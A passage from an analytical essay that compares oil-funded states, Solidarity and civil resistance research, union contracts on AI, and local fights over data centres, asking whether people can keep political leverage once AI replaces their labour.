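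Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) on such comparisons, using data going back to 1800. They found no evidence that oil hindered democracy. They judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited or seen no effect, and that the other eight might have suffered.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s but wrong about the decades since. Most oil countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had made much more progress. The long time span also hid a change in who received the money. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the late 1960s a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments then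 took over the industry in a wave of nationalisations that peaked between 1973 and 1976.

From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross used fixed effects. In 2017, Lall repeated the analysis with a method that fills in missing data, and the results supported their finding.

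Ross later suggested that both sides could be partly right, because oil income that stays high for years seems to help autocrats keep power, while short-term rises and falls make no consistent difference. He also cited a pooled analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, accept that oil affects politics but argue that any curse exists overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think survivorship bias among the small emirates there distorts the statistics. Some of these emirates might not have survived as separate countries without oil, so the data lack the oil-poor emirates needed for a fair comparison. After correcting for this, they found no evidence of a curse. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite being major oil producers, and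 oil may even have helped some new democracies to last. Ross's first study partly supports Smith and Waldner, because his estimate of oil's effect fell by about 60% when he accounted for the Arabian Peninsula as a separate region.

Together, these studies show that a large and lasting oil income probably helps an existing autocracy survive if the government controls the money. The clearest examples are in the Gulf. There is much less evidence that oil turns democracies into autocracies. Some studies find that it makes democracies more stable, and others find no such effect.

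Rulers who don't need their people vary widely in how well they treat them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Equatorial Guinea did not export much oil until the 1990s. But Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, also finds that Equatorial Guinea's ruling family has largely neglected the population, and that existing theories do little to explain why Gulf rulers have been so much more generous.

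The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison with Oman, think rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan fought an armed rebellion in Dhofar province until the mid-1970s. If Eibl and Hertog are right, people whose labour a ruler doesn't need can still win benefits by threatening the ruler's power.

### Norway

When Norway found its first major oilfield in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. It also had many organisations that ordinary people ran. The main union federation and the employers had bargained under a national agreement since 1935, and farmers owned large dairy cooperatives.

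Norway kept taxing wages and spending heavily after the oil money arrived. The state puts its oil revenue into a fund, now worth more than $1.7 trillion, that invests abroad. A budget guideline limits withdrawals to an average of about 3% of the fund's value a year. The government therefore still needs people who work and pay taxes, even though it has enough oil money to rely on them less. It also did not use oil money to put most citizens on the state payroll. Herb notes that the public sector employs a smaller share of workers in Norway than in Denmark.

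We can't tell from Norway alone which institutions prevent the resource curse, though it is often cited as proof that good ones do, because its unions, courts, newspapers and elections were all strong at the same time. Norway was also already fairly rich, and Ross's model predicts that oil does little harm in rich countries. Oil was a smaller part of its economy than in the Gulf. Chirkova puts raw materials at 62% of Norway's exports, but income from resource rents at only 9% of its national output.

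Venezuela's history suggests that strong organisations are not enough to protect democracy if they depend on the same money as the government. The country became a democracy in 1958, with large parties and unions. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that oil revenue paid for the agreement among elites that made democracy possible. But the main union federation had close ties to the largest party, and the parties relied on oil money to keep their supporters content. Income per person peaked in 1977, and oil prices fell in the 1980s. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in 1998 and then weakened the country's democratic institutions. Norway's unions, by contrast, got most of their money from members' dues.

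### Kuwait and its neighbours

Kuwait is a harder test than Norway because it was never a full democracy. Like Qatar and the UAE, it has a ruling family, enormous oil wealth and a large foreign workforce, but unlike them it has had a powerful elected parliament for much of the time since 1963. Herb (2016), in *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly*, traces the parliament's power to a clause in the 1962 constitution that lets a majority of elected members remove a minister. They have never done so, but several ministers resigned because they expected to lose the vote. Bahrain's lower house needs a two-thirds majority to remove a minister, and the other Gulf parliaments have no such power.

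Jill Crystal, who compared Kuwait with Qatar in a 1990 book, attributed the difference to Kuwait's merchants, who had been more numerous and powerful than Qatar's. Before oil, Kuwait's ruler depended on taxes from their trade and pearl fishing, and the merchants could leave. Several of the leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain around 1910 in protest at new taxes, and the ruler had to persuade them to return. In 1938 the merchants forced a later ruler to accept an elected council, though he dissolved it within months. Once Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, its government no longer needed the merchants' money. Crystal argued that they gave up much of their political influence in return for a protected share of the new wealth, which made them richer but more dependent on the state.

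Herb tested this explanation by adding more countries. In the first decade of the twentieth century, about 34 steamships a year called at Kuwait, compared with 50 at Dubai and 65 at Manama in Bahrain. All three ports had many merchants and, in the late 1930s, movements for an elected council, but only Kuwait ended up with a strong parliament. Kuwait's merchants may have had closer ties to the rest of society, since most came from the families that had founded the town, but Herb doubts that this difference was large enough to explain Kuwait's strong parliament.

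Herb himself points to the threat from Iraq, which claimed Kuwait when it became independent in 1961. The ruling family needed its people's support, and the constitution followed a year later. Another scholar, Sean Yom, points to the 1930s, when Britain partly withdrew its backing as merchants were challenging the ruler. Both explanations fit Tilly's view that rulers bargain with their people when they can't rely on a foreign protector.

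Kuwaitis also had meeting places that the government found hard to close. A diwaniyya is a reception room, usually in a family home, where men meet regularly to talk about business, news and politics. Candidates visit dozens of them during a campaign. The political scientist Mary Ann Tétreault described homes and mosques as "protected spaces", because custom and law discouraged the state from entering them. After the emir suspended parliament in 1986, former members used diwaniyyas to campaign for its return. From December 1989 they held large meetings on Monday evenings, some of which the police broke up. The emir offered only a council with less power than parliament, and many opposition figures boycotted the election for it in June 1990.

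Iraq invaded two months later. Much of the government fled, and the people who stayed relied partly on their neighbourhood consumer cooperatives. These were supermarkets that local residents owned, with elected boards. Kuwaitis had set them up from the early 1960s, and by 1990 they sold most of the country's groceries. During the seven months of occupation, volunteers helped keep shops open, ration food and get supplies to families in hiding. People used the same neighbourhood ties to pass on news and distribute money that the exiled government smuggled in.

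This is probably the best example in the Gulf of community networks doing essential work after a state collapsed. But the cooperatives had built up this capacity with the state's help. The state had given them land and other support, and a ministry could dismiss their boards. Much of the food and money came from stocks and funds that oil had paid for. The residents added organisation, including shops within walking distance and people their neighbours already trusted. That was enough to help people through seven months of occupation, but foreign armies were needed to end it.

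The occupation also gave the opposition leverage it had lacked in January. The exiled ruling family needed to show foreign governments that Kuwaitis still supported it. In October 1990 it met opposition leaders, merchants and others in the Saudi city of Jeddah and promised to restore the constitution. Kuwait elected a new parliament in 1992. The timing supports Herb, since the Iraqi threat achieved what months of meetings in diwaniyyas had not. But the meetings probably mattered too, because they had kept together a group of leaders who agreed on what to demand. Bahrain, whose ruler dissolved parliament in 1975, did not elect another until 2002.

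Kuwaitis used their parliament mainly to defend their share of the oil money. Herb argues that they had little reason to support private businesses, which paid few taxes and mostly hired foreigners, so they pressed for state jobs and benefits. In the UAE, where citizens have little say, the ruling families and other large investors allowed mass immigration and promoted property development, which made the economy much more diverse. Citizens of both countries lived well, but Kuwaitis had more influence over how the state used its wealth. Foreign residents, who are the majority in both countries, had almost no influence.

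Kuwait's parliament lost its power again in May 2024, when the emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years after repeated deadlock between members and the cabinet. No campaign like the Monday meetings emerged in the following months. Many Kuwaitis had grown tired of the deadlock, and protest had become more dangerous. The government had withdrawn citizenship from some critics a decade earlier, and after the suspension it took citizenship from tens of thousands of people, most of whom had gained it through marriage or other forms of naturalisation. Kuwaitis who lose their citizenship can also lose the job, housing support and free health care that come with it.

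The diwaniyyas and cooperatives therefore seem to have helped people use opportunities, but they did not create those opportunities and could not protect parliament on their own. Organised Kuwaitis won major concessions when the ruling family needed public support, but when it didn't, the same networks could keep pressing a demand for years and still not enforce it.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

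The Gulf states already resemble some forecasts of an automated economy. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work, while most citizens depend on income from the state. In the UAE, non-citizens make up 88% of the population, according to Herb. Citizens have relatively little power, and they have a reason to keep foreigners from becoming citizens, because each new citizen would take a share of the same oil money. People who lived on payments from AI companies could likewise come to see immigrants as a threat to their share.

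The comparison probably understates the danger from AI, because oil states still needed human soldiers, officials and oil workers. The last shah of Iran spent much of the country's oil revenue on his armed forces, but in 1978 oil workers went on strike, and the following February the army's commanders declared themselves neutral. Mosques and merchants with their own sources of money had helped organise the revolution. A government with automated oilfields and security forces would have had much less to fear from any of these groups.

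Oil states also sold their oil to countries that needed workers. Many of those countries were democracies, and Kuwait's people got their country back because some of them sent armies. If AI replaces most workers everywhere, there may be no such countries left to help. Oil income can also collapse. One study found that when foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in Jordan in the 1980s, people pressed the government harder for representation. AI income could also fluctuate, but it would not run out as an oilfield does.

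On the other hand, AI could make goods and services far cheaper, whereas oil paid for imports without making most of them cheaper to produce. If AI cut the cost of food, medicine and building, a government could meet everyone's basic needs with a small part of its revenue, and a cooperative could support its members on a much smaller budget. But low costs would not make a ruler share. Equatorial Guinea's government could have afforded to save many more children than it did. Land and energy might also remain expensive, and their owners could charge everyone else to use them.

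Many countries that adopt AI will also start from a better position than most oil states did. The Gulf monarchies had never been democracies when the oil money arrived. Many rich countries now have elections, unions and voters who are used to paying taxes, so the evidence from oil applies less to them. Norway is an encouraging example because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

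Who receives the income also matters. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to protect autocrats only after governments took the profits from foreign companies. Governments that took most AI profits might similarly become less dependent on their people, but if they left the profits with the companies, they would have less money to support people who had lost their wages. Norway collected the oil money but limited how much of it ministers could spend, so that they still needed taxes from people's work. Countries could adopt a similar rule for AI revenue, but it would keep governments dependent on workers only while people earned enough to tax.

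## Strikes, protest and refusal to cooperate

A lone worker who refuses an order is easy to fire, and a lone protester is easy to arrest. People know this, so they often put up with conditions that nearly all of them hate. A network can help by getting so many of them to refuse at once that the other side can't punish or replace them all.

### How refusal spreads

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how much collective action can depend on a few people. Suppose 100 people work at a shipyard. One of them will strike alone, another will join once one person is on strike, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. All 100 end up on strike. If the second person had wanted to see two strikers first, the strike would have stopped at one, even though everyone else was just as willing to join as before.

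Networks make people more willing to join strikes and protests and help them see who else is willing. Colleagues who have known one another for years can speak candidly and trust each other's promises to walk out. A public meeting does more than private complaints because everyone there sees the turnout and knows that the others see it too. A strike fund that pays part of people's rent makes them less cautious. If strikers have friends and relatives in the police, officers may hesitate to use force against them.

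### Solidarity in Poland

Polish workers rebelled several times before they founded Solidarity, the first independent trade union in the Soviet bloc. Bartkowski (2009), in *Poland's Solidarity Movement (1980-1989)*, attributes their earlier failures largely to the lack of a coalition. In 1956 the authorities killed about 100 people in Poznań. The workers there got little help from intellectuals, many of whom still thought they could improve communism by working inside it. In 1968 students and intellectuals protested, and the government brought in workers to demonstrate against them. In 1970 workers in the coastal cities rebelled and 45 of them died, while the students stayed at home.

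This changed in 1976, when police arrested hundreds of workers after strikes over food prices. Intellectuals set up a committee that paid for the workers' lawyers and supported their families. By the end of 1979, opposition groups were producing more than 400 underground publications. Pope John Paul II, a Pole, visited that year and drew millions to open-air masses, with no police in sight. Bartkowski thinks the crowds helped people overcome their fear by showing them how many of them there were.

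The government raised prices again in July 1980, and strikes began. On 14 August workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk stopped work over the dismissal of Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator and activist. Lech Wałęsa, an electrician the yard had dismissed in 1976, led them. Two days later the management offered higher pay and gave them both their jobs back, and Wałęsa declared the strike over. Walentynowicz and several other women persuaded many of the workers to stay, because smaller workplaces had struck in support and would otherwise have faced the government alone. Within days, a joint committee represented more than 200 workplaces. Its first demand was an independent union. The authorities cut the telephone lines to the coast, but underground papers and foreign radio spread the news, and on 31 August the government gave in.

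Solidarity soon had almost 10 million members, including about 80% of state employees and many members of the Communist Party. In March 1981, after police beat several activists in Bydgoszcz, at least 12 million people stopped work for four hours.

On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in Poland. Security forces cut the telephones, arrested most of Solidarity's leaders overnight and broke the remaining strikes one workplace at a time. At the Wujek coal mine, police killed nine miners. The government relied mainly on special riot police. It had also kept conscripts in uniform two months longer than usual, which delayed the arrival of recruits who had spent the past year around Solidarity. The union's 10 million members could not protect it once the government could isolate each workplace and choose which forces to send against it.

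The union survived because its members already had other places to meet and other people to lead them. One leader, Zbigniew Bujak, an electrician from a tractor factory near Warsaw, avoided capture until 1986. Women took over much of the underground press and organisation while their male colleagues were in prison. Factory committees secretly collected dues to help people who had lost their jobs. Parishes handed out food and medicine, and hosted lectures and masses for the opposition. The union's Wrocław branch had withdrawn 80 million złoty from its bank ten days before martial law and hidden the money with the archbishop. Supporters abroad, including the US government, sent more money. But the underground union could no longer bring the country to a halt, and few people joined the national strike it called for November 1982.

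For the next six years neither side could defeat the other, and the economy got worse. The government knew it lacked the public support to carry out serious reforms. After two waves of strikes in 1988, it agreed to negotiate. The Round Table talks, which ran from February to April 1989, made Solidarity legal again and let it compete for about a third of the seats in the lower house and all of those in a new senate. Solidarity had two months to prepare, but its newspapers and volunteers gave it an advantage over the communists, and it won all but one of the seats open to it. In August Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the region's first non-communist prime minister.

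The networks were only one cause of this outcome. Economic failure gave people a reason to strike in both 1980 and 1988, and left the government with little money to buy them off. Soviet policy mattered at least as much. In 1981 Moscow pressed Poland's leaders to crush the union, though historians dispute whether it would have invaded. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the region's governments. Hungary's communists also negotiated their way out of power that year, though the opposition there had far fewer members than Solidarity. Poland would therefore probably have become a democracy at around the same time without Solidarity. The networks better explain why Poland went first, and why its government had somebody to negotiate with. The 1970 revolt had similar economic causes but no coalition. It won a price freeze and a new party leader, but not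 an independent union.

Under martial law, the Polish government could force people to go to work but could not make them work well, so the stalemate hurt the government too. Automated mines and shipyards would have eased the pressure on it, as automated oilfields would have for the shah of Iran. The underground union was also funded by dues from its members' wages and by donations from countries where most people still had jobs.

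### The record of civil resistance

Solidarity is a famous example of civil resistance, in which unarmed people protest, strike or withhold cooperation to force a change. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win territorial independence between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded in 53% of cases and the violent ones in 26%. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019 and found similar success rates of 51% and 26%. A further 16% of the nonviolent campaigns had limited success.

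In a 2011 book with the same title as the article, Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to participation. More people can join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a large movement disrupts more of the economy. It is also more likely to win over people the government relies on, such as soldiers, officials and business owners. Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, gives the example of Serbia in 2000, where police ordered to fire on demonstrators pretended not to hear. Activists listening on stolen walkie-talkies realised they had won.

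Chenoweth also found that governments had almost always yielded when at least 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's peak event. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), one organiser called this figure "kind of a golden rule" among activists. But the figure is a poor guide to any single case. About a third of Poles joined the strike of March 1981, and the government imposed martial law within nine months. In Bahrain in 2011, protesters exceeded 3.5% of the population but still lost. The monarchy had recruited many of its police from abroad and Saudi Arabia sent troops to support it, so few of these men had relatives in the crowd.

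The statistics are disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data and found that Chenoweth and Stephan had misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance. Other results changed when they modestly adjusted the statistical models. They concluded that the data do not clearly show peaceful campaigns to be substantially more effective than violent ones, though they found no evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

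This criticism matters less for a union or a church, which is unlikely to be choosing between a strike and a guerrilla war. A bigger problem is that high participation may be partly a result of success. People join a campaign in large numbers when the government already looks weak, so larger campaigns would win more often even if their size did little to cause the victory.

Success has also become rarer. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded in up to 65% of cases in the 1990s, but in fewer than 34% between 2010 and 2019. The *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have ended in defeat. The two figures cover different sets of movements, which may not explain so large a gap, but both imply a steep decline since the 1990s.

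In 2020 Chenoweth blamed the decline in campaigns' success rate mainly on the movements themselves. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Organisers relied too much on demonstrations, which they could arrange quickly through social media, and neglected strikes and long-term planning. More than half the campaigns also had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Some of the decline in success may reflect how easy it has become to start a campaign. People launched 96 campaigns in the 2010s, up from 60 in the decade before, and many were probably poorly prepared.

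By 2025 Chenoweth put more weight on governments having learned how movements win. They train police to see protesters as foreign agents, pay off insiders, purge people they suspect of disloyalty and divide their security forces so that one unit's defection does not spread. This explanation covers more of the evidence than protesters' reliance on social media does, since armed rebellions and campaigns for higher wages and civil rights also fail more often now.

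### Union agreements on AI

A strike against an employer needs far fewer people than a revolution, and several unions have already won limits on AI by striking. In May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, began a 148-day strike. The studios had offered only annual meetings about technology. The final agreement barred them from treating AI output as a writer's work, a practice that could have let them cut writers' pay and credit. It also required studios to tell writers when material they received was AI-generated, and barred studios from making writers use AI. The agreement did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

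That contract expired on 1 May 2026, and its replacement lasts until 1 May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, the new agreement keeps all the 2023 protections. Studios must also notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the union can ask to discuss the terms, including payment. The union did not win a veto or a guaranteed share of the money. Much of the bargaining concerned the writers' health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry was hiring fewer writers. AI may not have caused the job losses, but they show a limit of such contracts, which control how studios treat the writers they hire but don't require them to hire any.

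Actors also struck in 2023 and settled without a strike in 2026. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that their new four-year contract allows AI performers only if they bring "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double. The union expects this to limit AI performers to a few unusual cases, but the phrase is vague and arbitrators may have to decide what it means. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that more than 90% of votes favored the contract, though only about 19% of eligible members voted. Low turnout can mean that members are content, but it can also be an early sign that the union is hollowing out.

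In 2025, after striking for almost a year, video-game performers won the right to suspend, during a strike, their consent for companies to create new material with their digital replicas. Without this right, a company could use the strikers' replicas to replace them.

American dockworkers have won the strictest terms on automation. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The resulting contract, which lasts until 30 September 2030, raises pay by about 62% over six years and bans fully automated equipment. Ports may install more semi-automated cranes, but must add a union job for each one. The dockworkers could win these terms because their strikes can hold up a large amount of cargo.

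The writers', actors' and dockworkers' contracts all end within a few months of one another in 2030. Until then, the contracts protect members even if AI makes those members easier to replace, because employers can't reopen the terms on their own. Afterwards, the unions will have to bargain with whatever leverage they have left. They could prepare by agreeing now to support one another's strikes, since port employers are likely to need people for longer than studios do.

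Most workers have no such contract. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and attempts to protect the rest by law have had mixed results. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a union-backed bill that would have required human oversight when employers used software to discipline or dismiss people. In Britain, *Strike while AI is hot*, from the think tank IPPR, proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, and giving unions new bargaining rights.

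People who try to stop AI companies from outside have had even less success. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) describes Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who helped to blockade OpenAI's entrance and became the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. OpenAI did not depend on her for anything, whereas it did depend on its staff. In November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could easily leave, and the board gave way within days. AI developers may therefore have more leverage over the technology than any other group of workers, although they stand to lose it as AI takes over more of their research.

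### How automation weakens each step

Automated surveillance makes it easier to find the people who start a movement. In the shipyard example, dismissing the one person who would strike alone is enough to prevent the strike. Secret police have always looked for such people, but they needed a huge staff. East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 employees and even more informers. Governments can buy software that lets far fewer people search messages and map friendships. *Autocrats' Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society* (Kerley, 2025) describes how a Chinese company offered foreign governments a commercial version of China's internet censorship system.

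Surveillance can also provoke resistance. Hager and Krakowski's *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2024) corrected their earlier study of communist Poland and still found more sabotage in communities with more secret police officers. The effect on protest was no longer statistically significant in the corrected model, which used few observations. People can commit sabotage alone or with a trusted friend, so surveillance may leave them angry while making it harder to act together. Cheap workplace monitoring could make sabotage riskier too.

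A government can also stop people from finding out how many others agree with them. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army shut down the internet to keep opponents from organising. Chenoweth reports that the army sometimes restored access after killing an activist, so that the news would frighten people, and then cut it off again. Even without a shutdown, AI could mislead people about how many others are on their side, for instance by filling a strikers' group chat with fake colleagues who say they are going back to work.

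Facial recognition makes attending a protest riskier, and Holdo notes its use against demonstrators in the United States and India. But it does not always keep people away. Hungary banned the Budapest Pride march in 2025 and allowed police to identify participants by their faces. Well over 100,000 people came anyway, and the police later said they would not take action against them. The crowd was so large that punishing everyone would have been politically damaging, even if the software could have identified them all.

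Strike funds are vulnerable because most money is now digital and can be frozen. Solidarity's Wrocław branch could hide its savings because they were in banknotes. In 2022, after the Canadian government invoked emergency powers, banks froze more than 200 accounts linked to truckers' protests. Kerley warns that digital currencies issued by central banks would make such control easier.

Replacing police and soldiers with AI would weaken protest the most, because mass movements often succeed when police and soldiers refuse to obey. They may hold back because they have relatives in the crowd, or pretend not to have heard an order, but drones would do neither. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, warns that unmanned vehicles could become cheap and loyal weapons against protesters. Governments still need people to build and direct these machines, but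 a ruler could choose a small group and pay it well. Bahrain's use of foreign police was a limited version of this approach. Employers could similarly use AI to keep a business running during a strike.

Movements can use AI too. Chenoweth describes an algorithm that searched video from Russian polling stations in 2018 and found hundreds of cases of people stuffing ballot boxes. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports that activists and researchers at a Harvard workshop wanted movements to use AI for tasks such as research and outreach, and to control their own systems where possible. Most also agreed that AI could not replace personal relationships. This seems right, and surveillance makes those relationships more important. People can no longer be sure that a human wrote a call to strike from an unknown account, but they can still trust a colleague of ten years.

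### Whether the theory leaves out resistance

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that theories of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers and say little about organised resistance. Jedlička thinks a smooth decline is implausible because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked revolts, including those of the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the later Swing riots. AI threatens the jobs of many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise, though they might face an opposing bloc of people whose incomes depend on AI.

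Jedlička adds that the conflict could begin before AI is powerful enough to cause the harm people fear. If enough people expect such AI to arrive, their reactions could change how companies develop it or whether governments allow it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". The writers' strike is a small example, because writers won limits on the use of AI when it could not yet do most of their work.

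The objection shows that the decline is unlikely to be smooth and may differ between countries, but not that resistance would prevent it. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines still spread. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often brief, that the outcome of a conflict over AI is uncertain, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades.

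Kulveit and colleagues also partly answer this, because they expect security forces equipped with AI to contain a revolt. Jedlička fairly criticises them for treating conflict only in passing, but offers little evidence that such forces would fail. Who is right therefore depends largely on timing. People who resist while governments and companies still need them have a reasonable chance of winning lasting terms. The fall in success rates since 2010 suggests that even very large protests may achieve little once machines do most of the work and much of the policing.

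Early resistance is harder to organise than Jedlička's argument implies. The Poles who struck in 1980 had just seen prices rise, and the Luddites' wages were already falling. Hollywood's writers acted on harm they expected, but they had a union, savings and a contract about to expire. People without those things have usually needed to feel the harm before they would take the risk.

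## Local opposition to data centres

People whose work AI has taken over can no longer win much by striking, but they may still be able to stop a data centre from opening near their homes. Data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, need land, electricity and often water, and in most places a developer can't get all of these without permission from local officials.

### Why AI needs local permission

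A large data centre campus can cover hundreds of acres, often farmland that a council must first rezone for industry. It needs a connection to the electricity grid or its own power plant, which may need a gas pipeline and an air-pollution permit. At each step, a public body can refuse, attach conditions or delay its decision. Residents can speak at hearings, sue, or vote out the officials who decide.

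Delay alone hurts data centre developers. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models how companies choose locations and finds that the time it takes to get power to a site matters more than energy costs or tax incentives. A late site also falls behind quickly, since the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

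This leverage does not depend on anyone's labour, because a company would still need somewhere to put its computers even if machines did all the work. But the residents' power comes from planning law, which higher governments can change. That power is also strongest before construction, because once a data centre is running, residents have few permissions left to withhold unless the owner wants to expand.

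### How much opponents have stopped

Three organisations publish running counts for the United States. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* covers that quarter. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives the total for 2025, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026.

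Heatmap Pro, the research service of a climate news site, counts only cancellations that followed local opposition. It finds them through public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) report its figures. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that the climate company Relae also counts stopped projects.

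| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | – |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | – | $260 billion |
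| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap Pro's figure for July to September 2026, about $130 billion, is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks its own total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. It is also uncertain whether local opposition stopped all of these projects. Of Relae's 16, local governments denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, but developers withdrew the other five, and a developer that is short of money may blame local opposition instead.

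Opponents have stopped a much smaller share of construction than the dollar figures suggest. Heatmap's $260 billion looks large beside the $800 billion or more that the biggest technology companies expect to spend this year, but developers would have spent it over several years. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) maps 181 American sites under construction and 539 planned. Relae's 16 projects equal about 2% of that total. The projects that developers cancelled in 2025 would have used 4.7 gigawatts, while the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027 alone.

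Many of the cancelled projects might never have opened. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that most had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. In Texas, prospective large users, mostly data centres, have asked for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the most the state's grid has ever supplied at once. Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data centre capacity. In the six months to June, they changed their forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for sites that the largest companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that companies lease.

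The firm has a commercial interest in calling rival estimates wrong, but its steady forecast is still good evidence that opposition has barely affected this year's capacity. The forecast is weaker evidence about later years, because the firm says early-stage projects tend to open in 2028 or after, so the recent cancellations would not show up in a forecast for 2026.

### Indianapolis, Saline Township and New Mexico

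In 2025 Google wanted to build a data centre on more than 450 acres, mostly farmland, in Franklin Township on the edge of Indianapolis. Residents formed Protect Franklin Township, gathered signatures and filled the public hearings. According to Latitude Media, they worried about utility costs, water and changes to the rural landscape. They wanted the city to refuse the rezoning outright. In September, as the city-county council prepared to vote, Google's lawyer announced that the company was withdrawing, so the residents had in effect blocked the project.

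That same month the board of Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,000 people in Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning land for a much larger campus. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The board feared losing an expensive case and settled in October. Opponents then asked state regulators for a full hearing on the electricity contracts, but the regulators approved the contracts in December without one. The campus is for OpenAI and Oracle.

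The township did get concessions from Related Digital, which agreed to pay about $14 million towards fire services, farmland preservation and community projects, to limit noise, and to use a cooling system that recirculates its water. The payment was roughly 0.2% of the project's value, which its backers put at $7 billion or more.

The settlement resembles a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises a community money or accepts conditions, usually in return for its support. The city of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed one in late 2025 with the developers of two data centres, who promised about $20 million. In both places a local government signed the contract, so residents depend on later councils to enforce it. A union or tenants' association that signed its own agreement could go to court itself to enforce it.

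Opponents of Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, lost the first vote but slowed the project afterwards. In September 2025 the county commission voted four to one to approve tax breaks for the project in return for payments of $360 million over 30 years. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, then went to court on behalf of local opponents, and others contested the project's state permits.

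The developers planned two gas-fired power plants. They asked to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from each, because stricter rules apply above that level. State officials calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months. The State Land Office also refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. In April 2026 Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, with a target of about 37 tons a year.

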